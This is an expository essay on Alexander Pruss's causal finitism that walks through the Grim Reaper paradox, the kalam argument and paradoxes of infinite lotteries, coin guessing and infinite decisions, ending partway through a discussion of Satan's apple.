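# Alexander Pruss's causal finitism and the paradoxes of infinite lotteries and decisions

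## From Benardete's puzzle to causal finitism, 1964 to 2018

Causal finitism is the thesis that nothing can have an infinite causal history. The causal history of a thing or event is everything that causes it, directly or through other causes. For example, the causal history of a loaf of bread includes the baker, the oven and the flour, as well as the miller and wheat that produced the flour, and the baker's parents and grandparents. Causal finitists hold that this list, however long, is finite, and that no loaf in any possible world could have an infinite one.

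The fullest defence of the thesis is Alexander Pruss's *Infinity, Causation, and Paradox* (2018). Pruss, who teaches at Baylor University and has doctorates in both mathematics and philosophy, bases his case on paradoxes. These are short stories about infinitely many machines, lottery tickets or coin flips, whose parts each seem harmless but together lead to an absurd result. The argument began with a story about a killing.

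### The Grim Reaper paradox

Fred is alive at 10:00. Infinitely many Grim Reapers have orders concerning him, and each has an alarm. When a reaper's alarm goes off, it checks on Fred. If he is alive, it kills him on the spot; if he is dead, it does nothing. The last alarm is at 10:30. The one before it is at 10:15, the one before that at 10:07:30, and so on, each alarm halving the time left back to 10:00. No alarm is at 10:00 itself. Nothing except a reaper can kill Fred, and the dead stay dead. (The clock times come from Rubio (2021), in a review of *Infinity, Causation, and Paradox*, where the reapers switch on a lamp instead of killing anyone. The logic is the same.)

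Fred cannot be alive at 10:31, because if he had still been alive at 10:30, the 10:30 reaper would have killed him. So one of the reapers must have killed him by 10:31.

The 10:30 reaper did not kill Fred, because Fred would have had to be alive at 10:15, and the 10:15 reaper would then have killed him. The 10:15 reaper did not kill him either, since the 10:07:30 reaper would have done so first. The same argument rules out every reaper. If we number the reapers backwards from the last, reaper *n* acts 60/2ⁿ minutes after 10:00. For reaper *n* to kill Fred, he must have been alive when reaper *n* + 1 checked on him earlier. But reaper *n* + 1 kills Fred if it finds him alive, so he is already dead when reaper *n*'s turn comes. Therefore no reaper killed Fred, which contradicts what we have already shown, that one of them did.

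Ten reapers would cause no contradiction. The tenth goes off about three and a half seconds after 10:00 and kills Fred, and the other nine find him already dead. A million reapers would cause no contradiction either. The contradiction appears only when there is no earliest reaper.

The pattern comes from José Benardete's 1964 book *Infinity: An Essay in Metaphysics*. His versions, as Schmid and Malpass recount in *Benardete Paradoxes, Causal Finitism, and the Unsatisfiable Pair Diagnosis*, involved deafening gongs, infinite firing squads, and gods who block a walker's path with impassable walls. All of them describe a series with no first member, in which each member acts if and only if no earlier member has acted. Philosophers now call any story with this structure a Benardete paradox.

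Oppy (2024) notes in *Jeepers Reapers!* that all parties agree such a story could not come true. They disagree about whether its impossibility is evidence for anything else.

### From reapers to an infinite past

Pruss (2009), in *From the Grim Reaper paradox to the Kalaam argument*, a blog post of 2 October, proposed that the paradox gives a reason to think that the past is not infinite. The kalam argument is an old argument for a first cause: whatever begins to exist has a cause, the universe began to exist, so the universe has a cause. Anyone who uses it needs some reason to rule out an infinite past.

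If an infinite sequence of events could stretch back into the past, each event could have been the building of a hotel room. If nobody ever demolished a room, the result would be Hilbert's Hotel, an imaginary hotel with infinitely many rooms. Each room could make one reaper, and the staff in room *n* could set theirs to go off 1/*n* minutes after 11:00. That would produce the Grim Reaper story, which is impossible. So both the hotel and the infinite past are impossible.

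Pruss was pleased with the conclusion but unhappy with the step about the hotel. Mathematicians can describe an infinite hotel without contradiction, and there is even a decent explanation of its origin, that God makes all the rooms at once. A reader of the blog pointed out that the same reasoning would rule out an eternal creator who can make things from nothing, since such a being could also make infinitely many rooms. Pruss called this a good criticism and said he had changed his view. His reply already contained causal finitism, since he now held that infinitely many rooms could exist but could not all lie in the causal history of one event, such as the end of Fred's life.

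Another reader objected that the puzzle might show only that time is not infinitely divisible, because the reapers need ever smaller fractions of a minute. Pruss conceded that the argument had an unstated premise here, though he thought a version of it would still work.

*A New Kalam Argument* (Koons 2014) developed the idea into a detailed argument that time had a beginning, and Koons later applied it to causes instead of time in *The Grim Reaper Kalam Argument*. The original puzzle assumes that Fred cannot die without a cause. Koons wanted to avoid that assumption, so the later version removes Fred and replaces the reapers with Grim Placers. Placer *n* puts a particle exactly *d*/2ⁿ metres from a certain plane, unless an earlier placer, which has a higher number, has already put one down. Placer 1 acts at the start of 1 B.C., Placer 2 acts a year earlier, and each further placer acts a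 year before the last, so the story needs no tiny fractions of a minute.

There must now be a particle near the plane. If there were none, Placer 1 would have found nothing there and placed one. Suppose the particle is at *d*/2ⁿ metres, which is Placer *n*'s spot. Then every placer before Placer *n* did nothing, including Placer *n* + 1. But no one before Placer *n* + 1 had placed a particle either, so it would have placed one. Placer *n* + 1 therefore both did and did not act, which is as sharp a contradiction as before but doesn't involve a death without a cause.

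An opponent could still say that the past might be infinite without any placers in it. Koons answers with a patchwork principle, adapted from the philosopher David Lewis, which says that situations that are each possible can be combined into one possible world if there is room for them. A single placer at work for a short time is surely possible, and an infinite past would have room for infinitely many. So if a placer's powers do not depend on its surroundings, an infinite past could contain the whole impossible line of them. The same reasoning applies to any chain of causes that runs back forever, because the contradiction returns if there is a placer at each link. Koons concludes that no event can have such a chain in its causal history.

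### The thesis and its two parts

That conclusion covers only chains, but causal finitism is broader. Schmid (2021), in *A Step-by-Step Argument for Causal Finitism*, states the full thesis: "Necessarily, every causal history is finite." Schmid also cites wordings from Pruss's book that mean much the same thing, including that nothing can be affected, directly or indirectly, by infinitely many causes, and that infinitely many things cannot causally impact one target state. Because causal finitism is a claim about what must be the case, it would not follow from our own universe just happening to have a finite past.

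Pruss (2017), in *A causal finitist definition of the finite*, suggested using causal finitism to define the word "finite". Roughly, some things are finite in number if one could pair each of them with a different member of some group whose members could have an effect in common. This definition makes causal finitism trivially true, and the substantial claim becomes that "finite", so defined, has the properties everyone expects.

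According to Pruss (2015), in *Two ways of violating causal finitism*, a world could violate the thesis in exactly two ways. It could contain an infinite causal regress, a chain of causes that runs back without a first member, as when every hen comes from an egg and every egg from an earlier hen. Or it could contain infinite causal cooperation, in which infinitely many causes act together on one effect, whether or not they form a chain.

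It is easy to see why there is no third way, at least where causes work in steps. Suppose that an event has infinitely many causes in its history, but that nothing in the history has more than finitely many *direct* causes. Then at least one of the event's direct causes must itself have an infinite history, because finitely many finite histories add up to a finite one. Pick that cause. By the same reasoning one of its direct causes has an infinite history too, so pick that, and carry on. The picks form a regress. (Making endlessly many picks takes a weak form of the Axiom of Choice, the axiom of set theory that, for any collection of non-empty sets, some function picks one member from each.)

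Pruss's example of cooperation is Newtonian gravity. In an infinite universe full of stars that obeyed Newton's law, infinitely many bodies would pull on every object at the same instant. Such a universe seems possible, and Pruss admits that this counts somewhat against causal finitism. But if the half of space to your left were empty and the half to your right were filled with matter of uniform density, the force on you would be infinite. At the surface of a uniform ball of radius *R*, the mass pulling on you grows as *R*³ while the pull of each bit of it weakens as 1/*R*², so the total force grows in proportion to *R*. If the ball grew without limit, the force would too, and you would accelerate infinitely fast to the right, which is impossible. It would be odd if the laws allowed infinitely many bodies to pull on one thing in some arrangements but not in others, since, as Pruss puts it,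 we can always ask what would happen if angels moved the stuff around.

The reapers break the rule in both ways, because infinitely many of them bear on Fred and what each one does depends on what the earlier ones did. In *From theism to causal finitism*, Pruss (2025) grants that it is "not crazy" to accept only half of the thesis, ruling out endless chains but allowing infinite cooperation. He thinks most of the difficulty comes from the ban on chains, because that is the part in tension with physics. The ban on cooperation is worth keeping because it resolves many further paradoxes, and the two bans together may make a more unified theory.

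Causal finitism rules out only infinitely many things contributing to the causal history of a single event. There can still be infinitely many stars or hotel rooms, as long as they don't all contribute to one event. The future can be endless too, which Pruss accepted in the comments on the 2009 post, on the condition that nothing comes after the endless sequence. One cause can also have infinitely many effects. If God made every room of Hilbert's Hotel in a single act, each of the infinitely many rooms would have a short causal history.

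This separates causal finitism from full finitism, the much stronger claim that only finitely many things can exist. Full finitism would also rule out the reapers, but it would rule out the infinite hotel and the endless future as well. Rubio reports that Pruss rejects full finitism in the book's first chapter.

### The adjustable alarms

By 2018 the core argument, as Oppy sets it out, had only two premises. The first is that if causal finitism is false, the Grim Reaper story is possible, and the second is that the story is not possible. It follows that causal finitism is true. Nobody disputes the second premise. The obvious objection to the first is that the story contradicts itself, and so is impossible whatever we think about causes.

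Pruss's answer begins with stories that do *not* contradict themselves. Keep the infinitely many reapers and change the alarms to 10:30, 10:45, 10:52:30 and so on, closing in on 11:00. Now there is an earliest reaper. It kills Fred at 10:30 and the rest do nothing. Or keep the original alarms and add one extra reaper at 10:00. (Oppy puts it at 9:59, which changes nothing.) The extra reaper kills Fred and all the others find him dead. Neither story contains any contradiction. All that separates them from the paradox is how the alarms are set, and an alarm is a thing with a dial on it. Laid out in premises, the argument goes like this:

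1. If something could have infinitely many causes, then infinitely many reapers could watch over one victim with their alarms in some harmless arrangement.
2. The alarms are independent: where one dial points puts no limit on where the others can point.
3. So if a harmless arrangement is possible, the arrangement 10:30, 10:15, 10:07:30 and so on is possible too.
4. That arrangement is impossible, because a contradiction follows from it.
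5. Therefore nothing could have infinitely many causes.

The argument depends mostly on the move from 2 to 3. To support it, Pruss imagines infinitely many tinkerers with free will, each in charge of one dial. In a passage that Schmid and Malpass quote, the tinkerers fiddle with the dials at around 9:30. Any one of them could turn her dial to the position it has in the paradox, whatever the others do. So they could all do it, unless "some strange metaphysical force" prevents them.

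That is an inference from "each could" to "all could together", which can fail. Any one runner can win a race, but it does not follow that they all can. Another of Pruss's examples, which Oppy also reports, seems harder to dismiss because nobody has to coordinate infinitely many free choices. It starts with the harmless story that has the extra reaper at 10:00, and gives that reaper a disable button with one tinkerer standing next to it. If the tinkerer presses the button, the story becomes the original paradox. The opponent has to maintain that the infinite array of reapers is possible, but that adding one button and one person able to press it is not.

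Premise 1 can also be doubted. Someone might accept an endless line of hens and still doubt that infinitely many reapers could watch one man. The dials give that person no reason to accept the premise, so the argument needs something like Koons's patchwork principle. Rubio points out another drawback. If infinitely many reapers can never target the same thing, then the harmless stories are impossible too, although nothing about them is paradoxical. Pruss's own conclusion is fairly modest. In the passage that Oppy quotes, he counts it as "a mark against a theory" if the theory forbids the paradox and allows its harmless variants. Such a mark has to be weighed against others, which is how the book as a whole argues.

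### The method and plan of the 2018 book

Rubio describes the book as a cumulative case. Pruss concedes near the start that it is often better to solve a paradox without revising metaphysics or logic. Causal finitism therefore looks like a drastic response to any single puzzle. But Pruss argues that a great many seemingly unrelated puzzles, in their most natural form, share a structure in which infinitely many items causally affect a single output. Causal finitism then explains why all of them are impossible, whereas a rival would need a separate explanation for each puzzle, or at least for each family of puzzles.

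Causal finitism also rules out Thomson's Lamp, a very different story. A lamp is off at 11:00. Someone flips its switch at 11:30, 11:45, 11:52:30 and so on, infinitely many times before noon. Is the lamp on or off at noon? Schmid observes that neither answer is contradictory, so the lamp is strictly a puzzle, unlike the reapers, which produce an outright contradiction. But the lamp's state at noon would have infinitely many flips in its causal history. A causal finitist therefore holds that the situation could never arise, and does not need to choose an answer.

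Schmid added to the case for causal finitism in 2021 with a version of the Littlewood-Ross paradox, in which two processes each fill an urn with numbered balls in infinitely many steps before noon. In the first process, step 1 puts in balls 1 to 10 and takes out ball 1, step 2 puts in balls 11 to 20 and takes out ball 2, and so on. In the second, step 1 puts in balls 1 to 9 and repaints ball 1 as ball 10, step 2 puts in balls 11 to 19 and repaints ball 2 as ball 20, and so on. The two urns look the same after every step, with balls 2 to 10 after step 1 and balls 3 to 20 after step 2. At noon the first urn is empty, because every ball has been taken out at some step, but the second holds infinitely many balls, because none was taken out. Schmid finds it incredible that two processes could match at every step, with no outside interference, and end so differently. The problem does not arise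 if infinitely many steps cannot contribute to an urn's final state.

Causal finitism's unified treatment of the paradoxes adds little if most of them have good solutions of their own. Rubio agrees that it handles the reapers and related paradoxes in a more unified way than any rival that doesn't revise metaphysics, but remains unconvinced that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

The order of the chapters follows the method. Chapter 1 introduces infinity and its paradoxes. Chapter 2 deals with infinite regresses and, Pruss says, contains the proof that the ban on chains and the ban on cooperation together amount to causal finitism. Chapter 3 covers the reapers and other deterministic stories. The next three chapters cover paradoxes of rational belief and choice: lotteries with infinitely many tickets in chapter 4, probability and decision theory in chapter 5, and what Pruss calls the Axiom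 of Choice Machine in chapter 6. Rubio places most of the argument in chapters 3 to 6. Chapter 7 refines the thesis and compares it with alternatives, chapters 8 and 9 draw consequences for space and time and for a first cause, and chapter 10 is a short conclusion.

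## Infinite lotteries and coin-guessing games, 1974 to 2025

In Pruss's paradoxes of belief and choice, someone follows rules of reasoning that work well in ordinary life and reaches an absurd result, rather than a contradiction as in the Grim Reaper story. For example, they might accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Several of these paradoxes start from the same strange lottery.

### One ticket for every number

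The lottery has tickets numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each ticket has the same chance of winning. In 1974 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti claimed that we should be able to make sense of such a lottery, as Bartha (2004) recounts in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*. But it is hard to assign a number to each ticket's chance of winning.

Suppose each ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Then the first two million tickets have a combined probability of 2, but no probability can be greater than 1. With a smaller positive probability, it takes more tickets to exceed 1, but the total for the whole lottery is still infinite. If each ticket has probability zero instead, the total is 0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0, although one ticket is certain to win.

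That last sum relies on countable additivity, the rule that if mutually exclusive events can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. De Finetti rejected this rule and kept only finite additivity, which lets us add the probabilities of any finite number of tickets but not of all the tickets at once. Each ticket then has probability zero, as does any set of a million tickets, but the probability that some ticket wins is 1. De Finetti thought countable additivity was the stranger rule, because anyone who follows it has to put, say, at least 99% of the probability on some finite set of tickets and leave at most 1% for the infinitely many others. He could not see why a formal axiom should force us to favour some tickets over others.

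Zero still seems too low a probability for a ticket that might win, so some philosophers use infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and every other such fraction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* describes a system that gives every ticket the same infinitesimal probability and assigns a probability to every set of tickets, but requires a new rule for infinite sums.

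Pruss replies in *Infinitesimals are too small for countably infinite fair lotteries* (2014) that these numbers are much too small. He gives a short version of the argument in an earlier post, *Why infinitesimals are too small to help with infinite lotteries* (2012). If someone told you that a lottery had three tickets, each with a chance of 1/100, and that one of them was sure to win, you would say that the chances were too small. In an unfair infinite lottery, the tickets can have chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, as they should. The fair lottery has just as many tickets, yet it gives each one a chance infinitely smaller than that of the corresponding ticket in the unfair lottery.

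In a finite lottery, lowering every ticket's chance must lower the total. Defenders of infinitesimals must deny that this holds for infinite lotteries, but they may not mind, since they have already changed the rule for infinite sums. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018) defend infinitesimals against Pruss and other critics in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*. But most of Pruss's paradoxes arise whether a ticket's chance is zero or infinitesimal.

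### Bets and beliefs about the lottery

Suppose you draw ticket number 4,000,000 and are about to draw another. Only 3,999,999 tickets are lower and infinitely many are higher, so you should be nearly certain that the next one will be higher. The same reasoning applies whatever number you draw. Pruss (2015), building on an observation of Bartha's, imagines someone shuffling a hundred tickets from the lottery and handing them to you one at a time. Each time, you are nearly certain that the next ticket will be higher than the last. But a shuffled pile of a hundred different numbers is almost never in ascending order, and on average half of your 99 predictions will be wrong. Even if you know this in advance, you will still be nearly certain about each next ticket.

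The philosopher of science John Norton (2017), in *How to build an infinite lottery machine*, finds a fallacy in the two-ticket version. Each number has only finitely many numbers below it, but it does not follow that only finitely many *pairs* of numbers have the lower one second. He is right, so before you look at either ticket you have no reason to expect the second to be higher. But a puzzle remains, because you are at fifty-fifty now and know that seeing the first ticket, whatever its number, will make you nearly certain that the second is higher. This violates conglomerability, the principle that if your confidence in something would be high whatever you learned, it should be high already.

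Someone who knows that you assign an infinitesimal probability to each ticket in a fair infinite lottery can exploit this. In Pruss (2012), *Infinite lotteries and infinitesimal probabilities*, a person tosses a fair coin out of your sight. If it lands tails, she runs the fair lottery. If it lands heads, she runs an unfair one, where ticket *n* has probability 1/2ⁿ. Then she truthfully announces the winning number, say 10. The chance of a 10 was 1/1024 given heads but infinitesimal given tails, so Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, makes you all but certain that the coin landed heads. The same would have happened with any other number.

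The 2018 book uses the same trick in a more startling case with a hundred coins, where she runs the unfair lottery only if all of them land heads, which has a chance of about one in 10³⁰. Let *u* be the infinitesimal chance of any given ticket in the fair lottery. After she announces ticket *n*, the odds in favour of a hundred heads are roughly 1/2¹⁰⁰⁺ⁿ to *u*. The first number is an ordinary positive number and *u* is infinitely smaller, so you end up nearly certain of a hundred heads without seeing any of the coins. If you were planning to bet on the coins, you ought to pay her not to announce the ticket.

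The lottery also allows a Dutch book, a set of bets that look acceptable one by one but together lose money whatever happens. You take one bet for each ticket. For bet *n* you receive 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ dollars, and you must pay a dollar if ticket *n* wins. So you get 25 cents for ticket 1, 12.5 cents for ticket 2, and so on, for a total of 50 cents. Each bet is favorable because the risk of having to pay is zero or infinitesimal. But some ticket wins, so you pay a dollar and lose 50 cents overall.

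Bartha discusses a simpler version in which each bet is exactly fair. He suggests that you might escape the problem by having no fair price for a bet on a single ticket and being willing only to swap a bet on one ticket for a bet on another. In his view, any positive price for a ticket is too high and zero is too low. But someone who thinks every positive price is too high should gladly accept 25 cents to take on the risk, so the version above still works against them.

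*Dutch Books and infinite sequences of coin tosses* (Pruss 2015) gives a case that blocks what seems a more promising reply, which is to blame the infinitely many bets. It replaces the lottery with an infinite sequence of fair coins and uses only two packages of bets, each containing finitely many. A person who thinks it makes no difference which coin is which, and who would gladly pay $1 to win $1.25 unless the coins all land the same way, will buy both packages for $1 each. Together the packages never pay more than $1.25. The construction uses the Axiom of Choice.

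An organiser can even rig the infinite lottery by improving everyone's chances. Suppose person *n* holds ticket *n*. The organiser offers to exchange it for two tickets, 20*n* − 10 and 20*n*. Person 1 gets tickets 10 and 20, person 2 gets 30 and 40, and so on. Everybody accepts, since two tickets are better than one. The organiser then holds every ticket whose number is not a multiple of ten.

Pruss (2020) describes a version with definite odds, in which the tickets are all the infinite sequences of heads and tails and a sequence of coin tosses picks the winner. The organiser trades each person two tickets for one, but every ticket she gives out begins with four heads. She keeps the rest and wins with probability 15/16. Someone who says that each ticket has probability exactly zero can reply that twice zero is zero, so nobody had a reason to accept the trade. This reply isn't available to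 someone who assigns each ticket an infinitesimal probability.

That version has uncountably many tickets, too many to number 1, 2, 3 and so on, like the points on a dartboard. DiBella argues in *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity* that fair lotteries on the whole numbers are no more problematic than a uniform choice of a point from a continuous range, which is standard in probability theory. This could make us less suspicious of the lottery or more suspicious of the continuous choice, and Pruss leans towards the second.

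### Lottery machines

Pruss needs to show that someone could hold the lottery if causal finitism were false. One of his designs, from *Yet another infinite lottery machine* (Pruss 2017), adapts an idea of Norton's. You toss infinitely many fair coins and lay them out, unseen, in infinitely many infinite rows. Every row could turn out to contain exactly one tails. This has probability zero, but so does any particular arrangement of the coins, and one of them has to come up. A robot checks the array. If it reports success, each row gives you one draw of the lottery, and the number drawn is the position of the row's only tails. Nothing in the set-up favours any position over another, and you can draw again by going to the next row. The row HHTHHH… gives 3.

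When the robot checks the row, its report depends on every coin and so has infinitely many causes. Causal finitism rules out that report but allows the coins, because each toss has its own short history. Only the report could make the lottery fair from your point of view. Without it, you could still read a 3 from just three coins, but you wouldn't know that the row has just one tails, so you should treat it as an ordinary run of tosses. The first tails then comes in third place with probability 1/8, as in the harmless lottery with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

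Norton examined a range of machines for a different purpose. He wanted to know whether physics could permit such a lottery, if we stretch it as far as it will go without contradiction. Most of his candidates fail for reasons unrelated to causal finitism:

- A flea hops along a track of 100 cells, leaving cell 1 with probability 99/100, cell 2 with probability 98/99 and so on. It stops in each cell with probability exactly 1/100. With infinitely many cells, each of these probabilities of moving on becomes 1, and the flea never stops.
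- A pointer spins on a dial, and wins you a number if it stops at a rational angle, one that you can write as a fraction. There are just enough such angles to match the whole numbers, but the pointer hits one with probability zero.
- An array of coins encodes a number in the first row that has finitely many heads followed by nothing but tails. Norton thought that its chance of success was undefined. Pruss spotted a mistake, and Norton and Pruss (2017), in *Correction to John D. Norton "How to build an infinite lottery machine"*, show that the chance is zero.

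Norton later explained the pattern in *How NOT to build an infinite lottery machine*. A machine built from coins, dice and pointers can give a readable result, but only with probability zero. To raise that probability, the machine must sort its outcomes into sets that, as far as anyone knows, can be proved to exist only with the Axiom of Choice. The axiom guarantees that the sets exist but doesn't specify them, so nobody could read the result. This is less of a problem for Pruss than it may seem, since he needs the lottery to be possible, not likely.

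The most promising machine left is a quantum one. Norton describes a simple version in *How to Build An Infinite Lottery Machine*. A particle with an exactly definite momentum has no definite position, and its wave spreads evenly over all of space. The machine divides space into equal numbered cells, each with a detector. Measuring the particle's position makes one detector fire, and the number of its cell wins. Quantum theory normally uses the strength of the wave in a region to calculate the probability of finding the particle there. Here every cell gets the same value and the total is infinite, so at best we get equal chances that are not probabilities.

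It is hard to see how causal finitism would exclude this machine. Causal finitism limits how many causes an effect can have, but not how many effects a chancy cause might have had. When detector 7 fires, the obvious causes are the particle, whatever prepared it, and detector 7. A causal finitist could answer that the measurement covers all of space, so that every detector takes part in it and infinitely many causes contribute to one effect.

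But another of Norton's designs needs only one hydrogen atom. Its electron starts in an equal mixture of infinitely many energy levels and drops to the lowest one, giving off light whose frequency shows which level it came from. The frequencies get arbitrarily close together, so no instrument of fixed precision could tell them all apart. Any particular level, though, could be identified with some finite precision in a finite number of steps.

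The better objections come from physics. Standard quantum theory doesn't allow these evenly spread states, because their chances don't add up to 1. The electron's orbits also have no maximum size, so the universe would have to be empty of other atoms, and the slightest disturbance would knock the electron loose. Norton is willing to relax the mathematics. Someone who isn't can reject the machine because chances must add up to 1, but that old objection has nothing to do with causes. Much the same is true of the lottery that the philosophers Storrs McCall and D. M. Armstrong proposed in 1989, in which God simply picks a number, so there is one cause and one effect. Causal finitism rules out the lotteries that people would assemble from infinitely many parts, but Pruss needs another reason to reject a lottery that doesn't have infinitely many parts.

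### Guessing coins after an infinite past

The coin-guessing games suit causal finitism better, because their infinitely many causes are in plain view. Someone has tossed a fair coin every day for an infinite past and will continue until the year 2100. You know all the past results, and each day you guess the next one. There is a way to be wrong only finitely many times:

1. Consider every possible complete record of the tosses, from the infinite past up to 2100. Put two records in the same class if they differ on only finitely many days.
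2. Choose one record from each class as its representative. The Axiom of Choice guarantees that such a selection exists.
3. Each day, look at the past tosses. Only finitely many tosses remain, and they can't change which class the complete record belongs to. So you already know the class.
4. Guess whatever its representative has for today.

For example, if the past contains only finitely many heads, the representative might be the record with tails on every day. The true record and the representative are in the same class, so they differ on only finitely many days, and you guess wrong only on those days. Yet the coin is fair and no toss depends on the earlier ones, so you should be wrong about half the time. Pruss, who does not claim the puzzle as his own, points out that causal finitism rules it out at step 3, because your guess would depend on infinitely many tosses.

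*How to make an infinite fair lottery out of infinitely many coin flips* (Pruss 2014) uses the same classes to construct a lottery that works every time. Infinitely many coins are tossed, and each toss is marked 1 if it differs from the representative of the sequence's class and 0 if it matches. There are only finitely many 1s, so the string read in reverse is a whole number in binary. Turning over finitely many coins changes any winning number into any other, and the coins are fair, so every number seems to have the same chance.

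On 2 December 2015, Pruss's *Coin guessing without the Axiom of Choice* offered a strategy that doesn't use the Axiom of Choice, which an opponent could blame for the earlier results. You guess heads if there have been infinitely many heads so far, and tails otherwise. Only finitely many tosses are ever left, so your guess is the same every day. If there are infinitely many heads, you are right about all of them, and if there aren't, there must be infinitely many tails and you are right about those, so you are certain to be right infinitely often.

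This is a much weaker result. Someone who always guesses heads will also be right infinitely often with probability 1, so the only surprise is that the new strategy guarantees it. A reader objected that on any given day all the guaranteed successes might already be in the past, so the strategy doesn't help with tomorrow's guess. Pruss replied that it would still be surprising if a strategy could guarantee someone a reward, such as eternal happiness, offered for guessing right even once by 2100.

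He also noticed a stranger problem, which arises when an opponent places the coins by hand and always does the opposite of what you guess. If you always guess heads, every coin is tails, so you should have been guessing tails, and the reverse is true if you always guess tails. Each of you has a clear plan, but you can't both have followed it.

In his next post Pruss proved that if each guess uses only finitely many past results, some sequence of tosses makes every guess wrong. Had a strategy of this kind been able to give a guarantee, infinite information would not have been to blame. For any finite set of days, we can build such a sequence by starting with the earliest day and making each coin the opposite of the guess. The compactness theorem of logic extends this to all the days at once. Pruss's first proof used the Axiom of Choice, and he later found one without it.

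So the guarantee depends on infinite information. One could still accept a weaker claim than causal finitism, such as that nobody can *act* on infinitely many facts. When a reader suggested this about the betting paradox, Pruss answered that the weaker claim would not resolve the other paradoxes in his book. That is a fair reply, but it means that the guessing games alone don't establish causal finitism.

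### The dice game of 2025

On 20 October 2025 Pruss published a game that uses the same trick to pose a decision problem. Infinitely many people each roll a fair die and, before seeing it, must guess "six" or "not six". Those who guess right get a cookie, and those who guess wrong get an electric shock. An angel has sorted all possible sequences of rolls into classes and chosen a representative for each class. The angel looks at the dice and announces the representative of the class that contains the actual sequence.

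You could ignore the angel and say "not six", which is right five times out of six, or you could guess whatever the announced sequence has in your place. Changing one die never changes the class, so the announcement seems to give you no information about your die, and you should say "not six". But if everyone reasons like this, infinitely many people will almost certainly get a shock, whereas only finitely many will if everyone follows the angel.

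In this game, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, people who each do what is best for themselves end up worse off together. But here nobody's guess affects anyone else's cookie, whereas each prisoner's choice affects the other prisoner. This game works however the dice fall, while a similar one in Pruss's book works only if a certain rare event happens. Causal finitism rules out the cookie game because the angel's announcement depends on infinitely many dice.

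### Do the rules of reasoning still need repair?

Rubio doubts that ruling these games out solves the problem. One can derive the lottery paradoxes without assuming that the lottery is possible, because applying ordinary rules of belief and choice to an imagined lottery is enough to get bad results. Physicists likewise reason about frictionless surfaces without expecting to find any. Rubio argues that if the rules go wrong in the lottery, learning that no one could ever hold it doesn't fix them. He compares Pruss's answer to dismissing the St. Petersburg game, a bet with an infinite expected payoff, because nobody could afford to offer it.

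Pruss can say that rules of rationality are for agents who could exist. If nobody could face the lottery, no rational person ever accepts a sure loss by following those rules. The comparison with frictionless surfaces also supports him a little. A frictionless surface is close to a very slippery one, but the lottery's oddities don't appear in very large finite lotteries. With a million tickets, drawing number 10 makes you expect a higher number next, but drawing number 999,990 makes you expect a lower one.

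I don't think this is enough, because people have to reason without knowing whether causal finitism is true. Someone who is 90% confident in it still has to decide what to believe about the hundred coins if it is false, and the usual rules lead to the same absurd conclusion. Pruss can't dismiss the question as meaningless either, since his own argument depends on working out what a rational person would do in the lottery.

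Pruss has at times taken the other side seriously. In the comments on Pruss (2014), *How to run an infinite fair lottery*, he wrote that "*something* needs a deep rethinking" but that he did not know whether it was the metaphysics or the epistemology. He mentioned the option of assigning no probabilities at all when the evidence is evenly balanced among infinitely many outcomes. He also feared that a moderate finitism would not be enough, because an infinite future of coin tosses would raise the same problem. He later answered that the tosses are harmless as long as no single event depends on all of them.

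Pruss (2022) goes further and considers giving up dominance, the rule that you should prefer an option that does better however things turn out. In a lottery where ticket *n* pays 1/*n* dollars, you are sure to win something, but for any amount you name, you are nearly certain to win less. He suggests that such a game may be worth nothing.

Norton would change the rules of probability more drastically. He holds that renumbering the tickets in a truly fair lottery can't change any chances. Renumbering can turn the even tickets into just the multiples of four, or into just the other even numbers, so each half of the even tickets has the same chance as all of them together. If chances add, that chance must be zero, and the same goes for the odd tickets. But some ticket must win, so even finite additivity fails, and Norton concludes that chances in this lottery are not probabilities.

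Rubio's objection seems right about the lottery, especially since causal finitism may not rule out the quantum version. It has less force against the coin-guessing game. If that game took place, good rules would give bad advice, but someone would also correctly predict all but finitely many of infinitely many fair tosses. A theory that rules this out leaves no such feat to explain.

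## Infinitely many choices, unbounded stakes and infinite worlds, since 2004

Causal finitism can resolve a paradox only if some event in the story would have infinitely many causes. The coin-guessing games meet that condition, but many similar-looking puzzles about infinity and choice don't. We can tell them apart by checking what each outcome in a story depends on.

### Satan's apple

Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Eve may take as many as she likes. God will expel her from the Garden for greed if she takes infinitely many, but there is no penalty for taking only finitely many. Either way, she gets to eat what she has taken. Above all she wants to stay in the Garden, and after that to eat as much apple as possible.

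Satan advises Eve to consider each piece separately. If she is going to take only finitely many of the others, taking piece 1 gives her more apple and does no harm. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, she will have to leave the Garden anyway, and piece 1 will be some consolation. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so Eve takes them all and has to leave.

The story comes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, published in *Mind* in 2004. Their solution depends on whether Eve decides about all the pieces at once or one at a time.

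If Eve decides about all the pieces at once, Satan's argument contains a mistake. Taking piece 1 is better than refusing it, whatever she does about the rest, but it doesn't follow that she should choose a selection that includes piece 1. It would follow if her options were finite, as when you choose an outfit from finitely many clothes. Suppose your green trousers go better than your other trousers with anything else you might wear. Some outfit must be best, and it includes the green trousers, because they would improve any outfit that lacked them. But Eve has no best selection. A million pieces are better than none, a million and one are better still, and infinitely many are worse than none. She should take some large finite number, but no particular number is the right one.

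She might instead decide piece by piece, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. If she can commit irrevocably to taking a million pieces and no more, she is back in the first situation. But the commitment has to be perfect, because if she had even a one-in-ten-million chance of weakening and taking each later piece, independently of the others, she would almost certainly end up with infinitely many.

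Now suppose Eve can't bind herself and is sure that taking one piece won't influence her later choices. She can plan to stop at a million, but when she gets there the next piece will be as tempting as the first. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality then requires her to take every piece. In their view, Eve suffers because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational. To make this easier to accept, they imagine infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles, each advising her on one piece. Advisor 37 can't influence the others, so he does best for Eve by recommending that she take piece 37.

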